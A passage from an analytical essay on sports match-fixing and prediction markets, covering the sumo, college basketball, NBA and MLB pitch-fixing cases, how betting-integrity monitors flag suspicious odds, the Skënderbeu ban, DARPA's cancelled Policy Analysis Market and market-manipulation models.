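Desperate wrestlers may try harder, so this result alone does not prove much. The return match is better evidence. The next time the same two men met, without the same pressure, the one who had needed the earlier win won only about 40% of the time. Extra effort on the last day would not explain why he did worse than usual months later, but an agreement to lose in return for the earlier win would. The extra last-day wins also disappeared when the press was reporting on rigged bouts. In 2011 Japanese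 police found text messages in which wrestlers had arranged bouts, and the sumo association cancelled its March tournament.

These wrestlers were trading wins to protect their own rankings, so the numbers don't measure how often gamblers fix sport. The test also doesn't transfer directly to basketball, because the incentive to shave points exists in every game with a spread, and a gambler who pays in cash leaves no return match to examine.

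### The college cases of 2026

In January 2026 federal prosecutors in Philadelphia charged 26 people over fixed basketball games. They alleged that more than 39 college players on more than 17 teams had fixed, or tried to fix, at least 29 games over two seasons, usually for $10,000 to $30,000 a game. Division I teams play more than 5,000 games a season, so this group would account for just under 0.3% of games over the two seasons. That is well below Wolfers's 1%, but it includes only the games investigators found from one ring. The case is also evidence that point shaving is a current problem, regardless of what the scores from 1989 to 2005 can prove.

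Shane Hennen, a Las Vegas sports bettor, pleaded guilty on 14 October 2026 to charges that included bribery in sporting contests. According to Field Level Media's *Vegas bettor pleads guilty to game-fixing, point-shaving schemes* (2026), prosecutors called him a fixer who worked with people who recruited and bribed players in college and the Chinese professional league to miss the spread. He then bet heavily on those games and arranged for others to do the same. A fixer does not need a strong team, because an underdog can also miss the spread if it loses by more than the bookmaker expected.

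Jalen Smith, the most prolific recruiter, was the first person sentenced in the case. He received six years in prison (Tupikova, 2026, *NCAA Point-Shaving Fixer Jalen Smith Sentenced to Six Years*). The players' sentences have varied. Dyquavion Short, a former New Orleans guard, received one day in prison and two years of supervised release (Tupikova, 2026, *Dyquavion Short Sentenced in NCAA Point-Shaving Case*). Prosecutors had asked for 18 to 24 months for Isaiah Adams, a former Buffalo forward whom the court also sentenced in November. Several major cases are due in 2027 (Rybaltowski, 2026, *Fixer in college hoops scandal receives six years in prison*).

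Smith, a fixer, was sentenced to prison, whereas in 1921 the players lost their careers and most of the gamblers went unpunished. Prison raises F for fixers like Smith and Hennen, whom a ban could not have punished.

### Jontay Porter

Porter was a reserve for the Toronto Raptors of the National Basketball Association (NBA). Before a game in March 2024 he passed information about his health to a bettor. Another bettor then put $80,000 on a parlay that would have won $1.1 million if Porter's statistics fell short of several targets. Porter played for three minutes, said he felt ill and left the court. The bookmaker found the bet suspicious and froze it.

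Those odds implied a chance of about 7%, which may be reasonable for a player who means to stay on the court. But Porter could miss every target at once by leaving early, without having to play badly in front of coaches and cameras.

The NBA banned him for life in April 2024. Later that year he pleaded guilty to taking himself out of games early so that others could win bets, according to News 12's *Cleveland Guardians pitchers Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz convicted in gambling conspiracy* (2026), an Associated Press report. Three other former NBA players have since faced charges of working with gamblers. One of them, Damon Jones, pleaded guilty in April 2026 to defrauding bookmakers.

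### Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz

Clase, who protected late leads for the Cleveland Guardians, was among the best relief pitchers in baseball. Prosecutors said the plot began in 2023, when an old friend from the Dominican Republic came to live with him. Clase told the friend in advance which pitches would be slow or miss the strike zone, and the friend and his circle bet on them. Clase usually chose the first pitch to a batter and often threw it into the dirt.

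The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) describes bets on individual pitches. In June 2023 the bettors won about $58,000 in a game against Boston by betting that one pitch would be both a ball and slower than 94.95 miles per hour. On 17 May 2025 Clase texted the friend during a game to ask whether the friend was ready, and about ten minutes later the group won $10,000. On 28 May two bettors lost about $4,000 because the batter swung at a pitch that looked like a ball. The friend sent Clase an animated picture of a man hanging himself with toilet paper, and Clase replied with a picture of a sad puppy.

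The indictment also covers two pitches that Ortiz, a starting pitcher on the same team, threw in June 2025. The stakes, payouts and alleged bribes are detailed enough to check against the fixer's condition. The last column assumes that each payout includes the stake.

| Game | Bettors' stakes | Payout | Promised to the two pitchers | Left after bribes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 June | $13,000 | $26,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
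| 27 June | $18,000 | $37,000 | $14,000 | $5,000 |

The bettors make that profit only when the pitch goes to plan. If one pitch in eight fails, the average payout is $22,750 against costs of $23,000 on 15 June, and $32,375 against $32,000 on 27 June. The bettors would have roughly broken even, because nearly all the gain would have gone to bribes. Clase also stood to gain as a bettor, since prosecutors said he supplied $15,000 of the stakes for the second game.

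His own reasons for taking part are harder to explain. His five-year contract was worth $20 million, an average of $4 million a year, and the payment for arranging Ortiz's first pitch was $5,000. If a ban cost him only one year's pay, the bribe was worth taking only if he put the chance of being caught below one in 800. He may well have thought the risk was that low, after two years of bets on his pitches without trouble. He may also have cared more about helping a friend than about the money, which the formula leaves out.

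Unusual bets on the two Ortiz pitches attracted attention that summer, according to TSN's *MLB, sportsbooks agree to establish limit on pitch bets amid gambling scandal*. Noticing them was an early success for bet monitoring, although the trial covered 18 pitches by Clase going back to 2023.

Prosecutors charged both men in November 2025 with two kinds of fraud conspiracy, conspiracy to bribe, and conspiracy to launder money. Unlike the Illinois prosecutors of 1921, they had a federal law against using bribery to influence a sporting contest. They could also cite the betting platforms' terms of use, which forbid customers from betting on information a player has given them privately.

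At the trial in Brooklyn, several gamblers testified that they had bet on tips that came from Clase. The defence said that supposed code words such as "roosters" referred to cockfighting, which is legal in the Dominican Republic. Ortiz's lawyer told the jury that none of the 20,000 exhibits showed him communicating with a bettor.

On 7 December 2026 the jury convicted Clase on all four counts. It convicted Ortiz only of conspiring to launder money and acquitted him of the fraud and bribery charges. Acento's *Emmanuel Clase y Luis Ortiz, declarados culpables en caso de lanzamientos amañados* reported that Clase faces up to 65 years in prison and Ortiz up to 20. The verdict supports the account of Clase's rigging, but the jurors evidently were not sure that Ortiz had joined the plot to fix the pitches, so the bribes in the table remain allegations in his case.

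### Limits on small bets

On 10 November 2025, the day after prosecutors unsealed the indictment and a year before the verdict, Major League Baseball (MLB, 2025) announced that its partner bookmakers would cap bets on single pitches at $200 and exclude them from parlays. These bookmakers cover more than 98% of the American betting market. MLB reasoned that one player can decide the outcome of a pitch that may not matter to the game, whereas most prop bets depend on several events and more than one person.

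The cap reduces N, the size of the fixer's bet. A bookmaker needs such a limit more than an exchange does, because a bookmaker's odds do not automatically move against a large bettor. With even odds and a pitch that goes to plan seven times in eight, a $200 bet gains $150 on average. The two main bettors in the Clase case used five accounts between them. One bet from each account would have gained them $750 on average, too little to cover a $5,000 bribe. They would have needed 67 such bets to pay the $10,000 promised for the first Ortiz pitch.

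Without the parlay ban, a bettor could get around the cap by combining a $200 stake with enough other bets to win thousands. A group could still recruit more account holders, but each one is another person who might reveal the scheme. The cap does not deter a pitcher who fixes a pitch as a favour to a friend and wants no bribe, though the friend can no longer win $58,000 from it.

In basketball, the rules have focused on which players people can bet on. After the Porter case, bookmakers agreed with the NBA to stop taking bets that players on short-term or two-way contracts would fall short of a statistical target. Porter had a two-way contract, which splits a player's time between the NBA and its development league for a fraction of normal pay. These players are the cheapest to bribe, and falling short is the easiest result for a player to arrange. The NCAA, which governs college sport, asked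 states to ban all bets on individual college players, and Ohio was among those that did.

None of these limits affects the points spread, the main bet in the Philadelphia cases. Bookmakers could hardly cap spread bets at $200 without losing much of their basketball business, and a fixer can still bet $89,000 on a game by dividing the money among several bookmakers.

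## How sport watches betting odds for signs of a fix

A fixer who divides $89,000 among several bookmakers may look like an ordinary customer to each one. Integrity monitors try to catch him by combining information from many bookmakers. They can also flag a single match, sometimes before it ends, whereas the economists' tests on basketball scores needed thousands of games to show a pattern.

Sportradar, a Swiss company that sells data to bookmakers and sports bodies, watches odds around the world. Members of the International Betting Integrity Association (IBIA), a trade body for licensed bookmakers, report their customers' suspicious bets to it. Both organisations have an interest in presenting monitoring as effective, because Sportradar sells it and IBIA campaigns for licensed betting.

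### From odds to an alert

A monitor starts by working out what the odds should be. Suppose two football teams' past results suggest that they will score 2.6 goals between them in 90 minutes. If goals are equally likely at any time, a simple model (the Poisson distribution) puts the chance of at least one more goal at

1 − e^(−2.6t/90)

where t is the number of minutes left. Say the score is 1–1 after 70 minutes, so a bet on three or more goals needs one more. The formula gives that a 44% chance. If nobody scores in the next ten minutes, the chance falls to 25%.

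The monitor then compares these figures with the odds on offer. Sportradar's *Integrity in Action* (2026) describes a system that tracks odds at more than 600 bookmakers, along with individual accounts at hundreds of betting companies. Suppose that after 80 minutes the bookmakers' odds, with their margin removed, still imply a 60% probability of a third goal. Bookmakers shorten the odds on whatever their customers are backing, so the 35-point gap suggests that people are betting heavily on a goal that becomes less likely every minute.

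Many gaps between the model's odds and the market's have innocent causes. One team may need a goal to avoid relegation, the referee may have sent off a defender, or the model may be wrong about the teams. The monitor sets aside the movements that the score or the news explains and passes the rest to analysts. At Sportradar, people review every alert before anyone acts on it. Monitoring during play matters because live betting featured in 77% of the football matches that the company found suspicious in 2025.

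The International Betting Integrity Association (IBIA) monitors bets through its member bookmakers. When a member notices unusual betting, it tells IBIA, which asks the other members whether they have seen the same. If the pattern still looks suspicious, IBIA alerts the sport's governing body and the betting regulator. Its members take more than $300 billion in bets a year, according to IBIA's *2025 Sports Betting Integrity Report*.

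Account records can expose a fix that barely moves the odds. In one football match, Sportradar found that people who rarely bet on corner kicks were staking similar amounts on them within narrow windows of time, while the match odds stayed stable. Outsiders usually cannot see a bookmaker's accounts, but anyone can screen Polymarket's public trades for similar patterns.

### Two counts that disagree

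Sportradar counts matches it finds suspicious, and IBIA counts the alerts it sends to authorities. The two totals moved in different directions in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sportradar, all sports | 1,128 | 1,116 |
| Sportradar, football | 730 | 618 |
| Sportradar, tennis | 69 | 78 |
| IBIA, all sports | 232 | 300 |
| IBIA, football | 81 | 110 |
| IBIA, tennis | 58 | 74 |

Sportradar's football count fell by 15% while IBIA's rose by 36%. Fixing in football cannot have both fallen and risen, so at least one of these changes must come from a change in what the organisation could see. IBIA's *Football and tennis continue to dominate suspicious betting activity* (2026) attributes the rise in its total to wider coverage and better analysis.

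Sportradar reports that the share of suspicious matches fell from one in 608 to one in 709. But the number of suspicious matches fell by only 1%. Nearly all of the improvement came from a rise of about 15% in the number of matches used to calculate the rate, from roughly 686,000 to 791,000. If the added matches were less likely to be fixed than the rest, or harder to monitor, the rate would have fallen without any change in fixers' behavior. Sportradar's *Sports Integrity Strengthens as Global Match-Fixing Declines in 2025* (2026) also says that the company monitored more than a million events, so it must have left some of them out of the rate.

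The association's alert counts also change after publication. Focus Gaming News' *IBIA* reported 219 alerts for 2024 and 268 for 2022, but the association now counts 232 and 285.

A betting alert is a reason to investigate and does not prove a fix. The International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA), which polices corruption in professional tennis, warns of this alongside its own alert counts and lists badly set odds, well-informed betting, a player's fitness or tiredness, and playing conditions among the innocent causes. ITIA investigators found no evidence of wrongdoing after one alert about an early-round doubles match at Wimbledon.

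IBIA says its data helped prove that 54 matches were corrupt in cases announced in 2025. Dividing 54 by the year's 300 alerts, which gives 18%, is a poor estimate of the share of alerts that were real fixes. Cases can take years, so many of those matches were probably played earlier, and investigators may fail to prove a fix that did happen.

### How often a flag is right

Even an accurate system can be wrong about half the time if fixes are rare. Suppose fixers corrupt one match in 100. A system catches 80% of the fixes and wrongly flags 1% of the clean matches. Out of 10,000 matches:

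- 100 are corrupt, and the system flags 80 of them.
- 9,900 are clean, and the system flags 99 of them.

That makes 179 flags, of which 80 are correct, or about 45%. In general, if π is the share of corrupt matches, s the share of fixes that the system catches and f the share of clean matches that it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged match is corrupt is

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

The proportion of flags that are correct depends heavily on π, the share of matches that are fixed, which nobody knows. If fixers corrupt one match in 1,000, the same system flags eight fixes and about 100 clean matches, so only 7% of its flags are correct.

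Human review makes such a system usable. Suppose analysts keep 90% of the correct flags in the first example and 5% of the wrong ones. They report 72 corrupt matches and about five clean ones, so 94% of their alerts are right, but 28 of the 100 fixes now go undetected. The calculation assumes that analysts can see something the software could not. If they look only at the same odds, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

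Sportradar reported 1,116 suspicious matches out of 791,000 in a year. Wrongly flagging 1% of those 791,000 matches would have produced about 7,900 false alarms, seven times the number it reported. Sportradar must therefore discard a great many flags or have an error rate much lower than 1%. This comparison reveals little about how many of the 1,116 matches were really corrupt.

### Skënderbeu

In 2009 UEFA, the governing body of European football, set up its Betting Fraud Detection System, which Sportradar operated. According to Football Legal's *KS Skënderbeu Case* (2020), the system covered all matches in UEFA competitions and in the top two divisions and the cup of every member country. Over several years it flagged more than 50 matches involving Skënderbeu, a club that won the Albanian league every season from 2011 to 2016.

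UEFA can first exclude a club for one season, to protect its competitions quickly, and then bring a disciplinary case that may end in a longer ban. In 2016 it excluded Skënderbeu from the next season's Champions League. The club appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which settles disputes between sports bodies and the people and clubs they govern.

The CAS panel had to decide whether the evidence established the club's involvement to its "comfortable satisfaction". This standard lies between the civil test (more likely than not) and the criminal test (beyond reasonable doubt). Panels demand stronger evidence for more serious accusations, but they also recognise that a sports body cannot search homes or tap phones.

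The odds evidence consisted of reports comparing the odds that UEFA's model had calculated for the club's matches with those that bookmakers had offered. The club objected that such statistics could not prove its guilt. Unusual odds show that people bet unusually, but not who arranged anything or whether anybody at the club took part.

The panel accepted much of this objection but still ruled against the club. In *UEFA's betting fraud detection system*, García, who was UEFA's main counsel in the case, discusses how CAS treated the reports. The panel separated the figures from the analysts' interpretation of them. It treated the reports as valuable evidence, but wanted other facts to support them, such as how the players had behaved on the field. With that support, it was comfortably satisfied and upheld the exclusion.

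A single flag with a 45% chance of being right, as in the base-rate example, would not satisfy the panel. But if a club played 300 honest matches and the system wrongly flagged 1% of them, the club would get about three flags, so more than 50 could hardly be bad luck. A repeated mistake could also produce that many, for instance if the model misjudged Albanian football, but then other Albanian clubs would get similar numbers. Even a long run of correct flags doesn't show who arranged the fixes, so the panel needed the other evidence for that.

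UEFA's disciplinary body imposed the longer penalty on 29 March 2018, excluding the club from European competition for ten years and fining it €1 million. CAS dismissed the club's appeal in July 2019 (CAS, 2019). AP's *Court upholds Albanian club's 10-year UEFA ban for fixing* described the exclusion as UEFA's longest ban on a club for fixing linked to betting. UEFA also said its staff had received death threats during the investigation.

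The club then went to the Swiss Federal Tribunal, Switzerland's highest court, which rejected its case in March 2020. The court reviews arbitration awards on narrow grounds and does not weigh the evidence again. Football Legal reports that the club lost because it could not show that CAS had violated its procedural rights. The ruling was therefore a weaker endorsement of the detection system than UEFA suggests when it says the tribunal confirmed that the system was credible and reliable.

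A ban on a club affects people whom a ban on players would miss. Owners and officials lose the income from European matches even if nobody can prove which of them gave the orders, and honest players lose their chance to play in Europe.

### Who acts on an alert

Tennis authorities created the International Tennis Integrity Agency (ITIA) as an independent body to protect the sport's integrity, according to the ITIA's *Annual Review 2025*. Its investigators record and assess every alert, and open a confidential investigation if the betting suggests corruption. They can demand a player's phone and interview the people involved. Messages and payments can then link a bettor to a player, which the odds alone cannot do.

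Tennis requires players to report any corrupt approach, much as Landis required of baseball players after 1919. Its standard of proof is lower than in the Skënderbeu case, since a hearing officer need only find corruption more likely than not. IBIA counts 24 sanctions in 2025 that involved its alerts, of which 16 were in tennis, against ten players and six umpires.

Some of IBIA's alerts fall outside the ITIA's jurisdiction. Of the 74 tennis alerts it raised in 2025, 29 concerned events outside the main professional tours. IBIA's *Integrity Report* (2026) records nine tennis alerts in the second quarter of 2026, two of which concerned such events. IBIA sent those two to the ITIA only as intelligence reports.

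The Macolin Convention, a Council of Europe treaty, tries to make up for the limited powers of sports bodies, which can ban a player but cannot arrest a gambler. It defines manipulation as improperly altering the result or course of a competition for an undue advantage, which would cover a single rigged pitch. Each party must be able to punish manipulation that involves coercion, corruption or fraud under its criminal law. It must also set up a national platform through which police, sports bodies, regulators and bookmakers exchange information. The Group of Copenhagen links these platforms across borders.

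The treaty opened for signature in 2014 and came into force in September 2019 with five parties: Moldova, Norway, Portugal, Switzerland and Ukraine. Other countries, including Italy and Greece, have joined since. Malta, which licenses many online bookmakers, held up the European Union's ratification for years because it objected to the treaty's definition of illegal betting, which depends on the law where the customer is. Under that definition, a Maltese licence does not make a bet legal in a country that forbids it.

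Sportradar partly credits the convention for the fall in suspicious matches in Europe, from 451 in 2024 to 385 in 2025. Over the same period, the numbers in Africa, Asia and North and Central America rose by a combined 120. Stronger enforcement may have driven fixers out of Europe, as the company suggests, but changes in where it looked for suspicious matches could produce the same pattern.

### What monitoring misses

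Illegal bookmakers do not report to IBIA. IBIA (2026) says that effective monitoring depends on a viable regulated market. This argument serves its members, who are licensed bookmakers, but it is sound. In the estimates for Africa in its 2025 report, offshore companies took about $1.7 billion, or a fifth, of the $8.4 billion that online bookmakers kept from customers' stakes that year. Some offshore companies may still share data, so a fifth is only a rough guide to how much betting there goes unmonitored.

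Watching odds covers part of this gap. An illegal bookmaker who takes too much money on one side may bet elsewhere to limit his losses, and those bets can move the odds at a bookmaker that Sportradar follows. If he accepts the risk or never notices the fix, the legal odds may not move.

Low-level matches are hard to monitor because their markets are thin. A modest bet from someone who knows that a player is injured can move the odds as much as a fixer's bet would, which raises f, the share of clean matches that the system wrongly flags. The players also earn little and cost less to bribe. Of the 26 alerts that the ITIA received in the third quarter of 2025, 12 came from the two lowest levels of men's professional tournaments. The agency warns against concluding that corruption is more common there, because far more matches are played at the lowest levels than at the top.

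The evidence is mixed on which levels of football are most at risk. Insider Sport's *IBIA flags 70 suspicious betting alerts in Q1* (2026) describes the risk as concentrated in lower-tier competitions, but Sportradar found 57% of its suspicious football matches in the top two divisions of domestic leagues. Both can be true because the top division of a small country may draw less betting than a lower division in England. Sportradar's figure also partly reflects differences in how it monitors competitions.

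A fixer can also bet too little to attract attention. Suppose every $1,000 staked on an outcome raises its implied probability by one point, and the monitor flags a rise of five points. If the fixer has raised the true chance from 50% to 90%, he can stake just under $5,000 at an average implied probability of 52.5%. He then expects to gain about $3,600 before paying the bribe. The monitoring limits N, the size of his bet, even though it doesn't catch him. If it took ten times as much money to move the odds, the same threshold would allow an expected gain of about $36,000.

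He can raise that limit by spreading his money over several kinds of bet on the same match, each with its own odds. He can also repeat a small fix many times, as the bettors on Clase's pitches did for two years.

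## The Policy Analysis Market of 2003 and bets that could pay for harm

Fixing a tennis match cheats other bettors and spoils a contest, but betting on war and terrorism could let someone make money by arranging a killing. In July 2003 two US senators accused the Defense Department of planning to allow such bets in the Policy Analysis Market (PAM), an experimental prediction market on the Middle East. The secretary of defense cancelled it the next morning, before it opened.

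### What DARPA planned

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds speculative research for the US military. In *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, Robin Hanson, a George Mason University economist who helped design PAM, traces the project to 2000, when Michael Foster of the National Science Foundation persuaded DARPA to fund research on prediction markets. Net Exchange, founded by the Caltech professor John Ledyard, was one of two firms that won grants. It brought in Hanson and his colleague David Porter, and later the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company.

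PAM would have covered Egypt, Jordan, Iran, Iraq, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Syria and Turkey. Traders would have forecast military activity, political instability, economic growth, US military activity and US financial involvement for each country and each quarter. They would also have forecast a few wider figures, including US economic output, world trade, US military casualties and Western casualties of terrorism. The Economist Intelligence Unit was to judge how much instability each country had suffered. It charged so much for this that the team gave up its original plan to cover the whole world.

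The designers cared most about combinations of events. They wanted traders to forecast, for example, how moving American troops out of Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and in neighbouring countries, and how that would affect oil prices. Such markets are hard to run because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of events. Eight yes-or-no events have 256 possible outcomes, so a full forecast needs 255 separate probabilities. In an early trial, a dozen students traded for real money over a few days and made only about a dozen trades, which Hanson calls a serious failure. The team then tested an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy or sell at a price it calculates. In the laboratory, six traders using it set 255 prices in five minutes, and those prices were more accurate than the ones produced by the other methods tested.

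An automated market maker can lose money to its customers, so it needs a subsidy. The team budgeted $50,000 for this, so it limited each bet to a few tens of dollars. It planned to start on 1 September 2003 with 100 testers, each given $100, and to open to the public on 1 January 2004. The press described a much larger market. The magazine Reason (2003) reported that the Pentagon expected 10,000 traders by October, at a cost of $8 million. By Hanson's account, the $8 million was the extra funding that Foster had requested, but not received, for the wider research programme over the next few years.

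### Cancelled in a day

Ron Wyden of Oregon and Byron Dorgan of North Dakota, both Democrats, held a press conference on 28 July. *Learning from Terrorism Markets* (2004) records that newspapers the next day called the market "unbelievably stupid" and "grotesque". The market was cancelled that morning. Hanson says that nobody from Congress had asked the team whether the accusations were correct or whether they could drop the offending parts, and that DARPA did not defend the project.

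PAM already had political trouble because it belonged to an office run by John Poindexter, a former national security adviser whose conviction for lying to Congress over the Iran-Contra affair had been overturned on appeal. The office also ran Total Information Awareness, a plan to search commercial databases for signs of terrorism. The Senate had voted that summer to end the office's funding over privacy concerns. Poindexter resigned soon after PAM's cancellation.

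Hanson says the senators were wrong to claim that people would bet on individual terrorist attacks. The economist Hal Varian agreed in a newspaper column quoted in *A Good Idea, Killed by Bad P.R*, which says the planned contracts were indexes of political, economic and military activity. But the project's publicity had encouraged this mistake. A sample screen on its website included the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a missile attack by North Korea, and DARPA had described the research programme to Congress in terms of predicting a biological attack on Israel. The index of Western casualties would also have paid someone who knew a large attack was coming.

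### Three objections and the designers' replies

Wyden asked why terrorists would not bet on their own attacks to raise money. The economist Joseph Stiglitz made the same point in general terms in *Terrorism* (2003), comparing the problem to insuring a house for 110% of its value, which gives the owner a reason to burn it down. Hanson replied that a terrorist who bet would be giving away his plans: "we're bribing them to tell us what they are going to do" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *Roll the bones*, 2003).

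This reply works best when the terrorist has already decided to attack and officials read the price in time. But if they stop the attack, he loses his bet, so he would do better to bet at the last moment or not at all. The reply also doesn't cover someone who attacks because of the bet. The limit of a few tens of dollars is a much better answer to that case, since hardly anyone would plan an attack to win so little.

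Wyden and Stiglitz also worried that enemies could mislead the government by manipulating the price. Stiglitz argued that anonymous trading in a small market would make this easy and could create false alarm or a false sense of security, but that without anonymity, people who knew about terrorism would be afraid to trade. The team had expected the concern about manipulation and ran laboratory experiments on it from the start. According to Dai and colleagues' summary of the published result, other traders anticipated the manipulators' biased orders and discounted them.

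*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) presents a less reassuring model, in which pushing the price can have lasting effects because other traders learn from the false price. PAM's designers had no good answer to Stiglitz's point about fear. A person with secret knowledge of a plot had little reason to risk exposure for $30, so PAM was more likely to collect analysts' judgements about instability than warnings of attacks.

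Many critics thought it wrong for a government to let people profit from deaths. Hanson told Reason that intelligence work already consists of paying for information. According to the project's description, analysts of the Middle East had long used oil futures, whose prices also respond to war. IEEE Spectrum's *Toward A Bettor Future* (2003) added that people had already traded on whether Saddam Hussein would fall. These replies show that PAM was less unusual than its critics thought, but they do not answer the objection that a public agency should not invite such bets. Stiglitz also complained that the rich could insure themselves against terrorism while other Americans could not, but this objection fails because nobody could insure much with a few tens of dollars.

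The Daily Omnivore's *Terrorism Market* (2012) cites a CNN report that Net Exchange would relaunch the market without contracts on assassinations or terrorist attacks. Hanson, by contrast, defended the idea of terrorism futures, which the senators had attacked, in *Designing Real Terrorism Futures* (2006). The blogger Peter's *Terrorism Futures* (2005) summarised Hanson's argument as modest: such markets might help to predict particular features of attacks, but markets on how security spending affects the harm from terrorism would be far more useful.

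### Traders who can change the event

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, gave what they believed was the first formal analysis of traders who can affect the event they bet on. In their example, a company's employees trade on whether a project will finish on time. The traders start with different opinions, receive some private information, dislike risk and are each too small to move the price by trading. Each can also spend effort to make the project more or less likely to succeed, which adds a positive or negative amount m to the log-odds of success, log(π/(1 − π)), where π is the probability of success. Each extra unit of effort costs more than the last.

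In this model, everyone who bets on success works to help the project, and everyone who bets against it works to hinder it. Their efforts usually cancel only in part, so some of the work is wasted. With two equally cautious traders, the net effect raises the chance of success when the price is below 50 cents and lowers it when the price is above 50 cents.

This is because a given m changes a probability most when that probability is near 50%. An m of 0.1 raises a 50% chance to 52.5%, but raises a 10% chance only to 10.9%. If the price is 20 cents, the optimist's estimate is closer to 50% than the pessimist's, so the optimist expects more from the same effort and works harder. The price still reflects all the traders' information, but the company's manager can no longer assume that the market has no effect on the outcome.

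A terrorism market would lack even this partial balance. In the model, both sides can change the odds at the same cost, but an ordinary trader who bets against an attack can do little to prevent one. An operator therefore has to keep the reward for causing harm small or remove it.

### A ceiling on winnings

Hanson had devised a kind of automated market maker, the market scoring rule, that limits the reward. A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the probability he gave and what then happened. In a market scoring rule, each trader changes the current probability to one he prefers, and receives the score for his forecast minus the score for the forecast he replaced. Under the logarithmic version, a trader who raises the price from p to r gains

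b ln(r/p)

if the event happens, and loses b ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)) if it does not. The parameter b, in dollars, sets the market's depth. As r approaches 1, the gain approaches b ln(1/p). With b = $100 and a starting price of 1 cent, that is 100 × ln(100), or about $461.

| Trader raises the price from 1% to | Gain if the event happens | Loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | $179 | $5 |
| 10% | $230 | $10 |
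| 27% | $330 | $30 |
| 50% | $391 | $68 |
| 99% | $460 | $460 |

A limit on stakes lowers the maximum gain further, but a small stake at long odds can still win a lot. A trader who can risk only $30 stops buying at 27% and gains at most $330.

The ceiling also applies to a group. If ten conspirators trade one after another, each is paid only for the price change he makes, and together they win the same $461. Baseball's $200 cap on pitch bets does not limit a group this way, because each new account can bet another $200. A plotter could win more if other traders first pushed the price down, but each tenfold fall in p adds only $230. He could also bet on several contracts that the same attack would affect, such as casualties and instability. PAM's $50,000 subsidy was meant to cover about a hundred basic markets and their combinations, or roughly $500 for each basic market, so $461 is about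 the right scale.

The same ceiling makes the price cheap to manipulate. A trader who raises it from 1% to 10% risks only $10 and makes an attack look ten times as likely. Another trader who is sure the chance is 1% can push the price back, but his expected profit is only about $7, which may be too little to interest anyone who knows the subject. PAM's designers could more easily keep terrorists from raising money through the market than keep a determined manipulator from distorting its prices.

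### Removing the reward altogether

A stricter approach is to design payments so that no trader ever gains from harm. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) calls such rules "principal-aligned", where the principal is the organisation that wants the forecast. The paper identifies every scoring rule that has this property while still rewarding honest forecasts. With n forecasters, the principal's cost under an aligned rule, relative to a rule that is not aligned, can grow in proportion to n. A similar result holds when the forecasters do not know exactly what the principal wants, or when there are limits on what they can do.

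Suppose a trader holds contracts that pay $70 if an attack happens. If the operator paid him a $70 bonus whenever no attack happened, he would have nothing to gain from one. But if only people who had bet on an attack got the bonus, they would collect $70 either way, so anyone would make that bet whatever they believed. The operator therefore has to offer the bonus to everyone, including people who forecast no attack. That costs $7,000 with 100 traders and $70,000 with 1,000, and because attacks are rare, the operator would pay it nearly every time. An ordinary market scoring rule avoids this cost because it pays for each improvement in the forecast only once, however many people trade.

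Small rewards are cheaper, but they can still corrupt a price if changing the outcome costs the traders nothing. *Trading On A Rigged Game*, by Chakraborty and Das, models two traders who also vote on the outcome, with a contract that pays the average of their votes. It shows that the result depends on how likely the second trader is to stay out of the market and vote honestly.

If he is very likely to stay out, the first trader sets the price at her best estimate of the average vote, and an outsider can usually work out her private information from it. She may still vote against her own opinion to help her bet. If he is likely enough to trade, the two collude, and outsiders learn almost nothing from a first price of 80 cents. In the paper's examples using the logarithmic rule, the price is informative only if he is at least 83% or 96% likely to stay out, depending on how sure she is of his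 opinion.

With b = $100 and a starting price of 50 cents, the first trader would make $47 from this collusion and the second would make $22. These sums would not pay for a bombing, but they might be enough to sway a committee member who has no strong view on a vote. A ceiling on winnings therefore protects best against harm that is costly or dangerous to cause.

### Order books have no such ceiling

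Polymarket and Kalshi match customers with each other instead of using a subsidised market maker, so a trader can win as much as others are willing to stake against him. Ibrahim and Zaki estimated that even in Polymarket's most obscure markets, a five-point move typically went with about $5,200 of buying. With a subsidised market maker and b = $100, a trader who raises the price from 1% to 6% risks about $5, a thousandth as much.

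If a trader spent that $5,200 raising a contract from 1 cent to 6 cents, at an average of 3.5 cents, he would hold about 148,000 contracts. He would gain about $143,000 if the event happened, compared with $179 under the scoring rule. Ibrahim and Zaki's figures cover contracts at all prices, and a contract at 1 cent may have much less for sale, so the true gain could be far smaller. It would still be much more than PAM could have paid. The designers' best answer to Wyden was that the bets were small, and that answer does not apply to the exchanges on which traders have since profited from the 2026 strikes on Iran.

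## Attempts to move election odds, 1880 to 2024

The Policy Analysis Market never opened, so Stiglitz's warning that outsiders would pay to distort its prices was never tested. Elections provide better evidence, because people have bet on them for well over a century and many badly wanted one side to look strong.

### Why a partisan would pay to lose

A partisan who buys a candidate's contract at 40 cents when the true chance is 30% loses ten cents per contract on average, but may think the loss worthwhile if other people see the higher price and act on it.

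Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, list the effects the trader could hope for from raising his candidate's price: more donations, better volunteer morale, higher turnout and a few votes from people who like to back a winner. They draw on the political scientist Diana Mutz, who distinguished donors who give because their candidate is slipping from donors who wait until the candidate looks likely to win. A higher price should bring in money from the second group, but it could make the first group less likely to give.

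The evidence that voters follow the leader is disputed. In an experiment with more than 23,000 Dutch voters, people became more likely to vote for a party after seeing genuine polls presented to suggest that it was gaining ground. The party's level of support made no difference. If betting prices influence voters as polls do, a visible rise helps a partisan more than a steadily high price.

Pushing also becomes more tempting as a market's reputation improves, since nobody would pay to move a forecast that the public ignores.

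### Party money on Wall Street and in Berlin

New York had a large, open market in election bets from 1880 to 1944. Betting commissioners held both sides' stakes and took 5% of the winnings. In 1916 people bet $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Newspapers printed the odds almost daily in the last weeks of a race. Scientific polls did not exist until the mid-1930s, so before then readers had few other forecasts.

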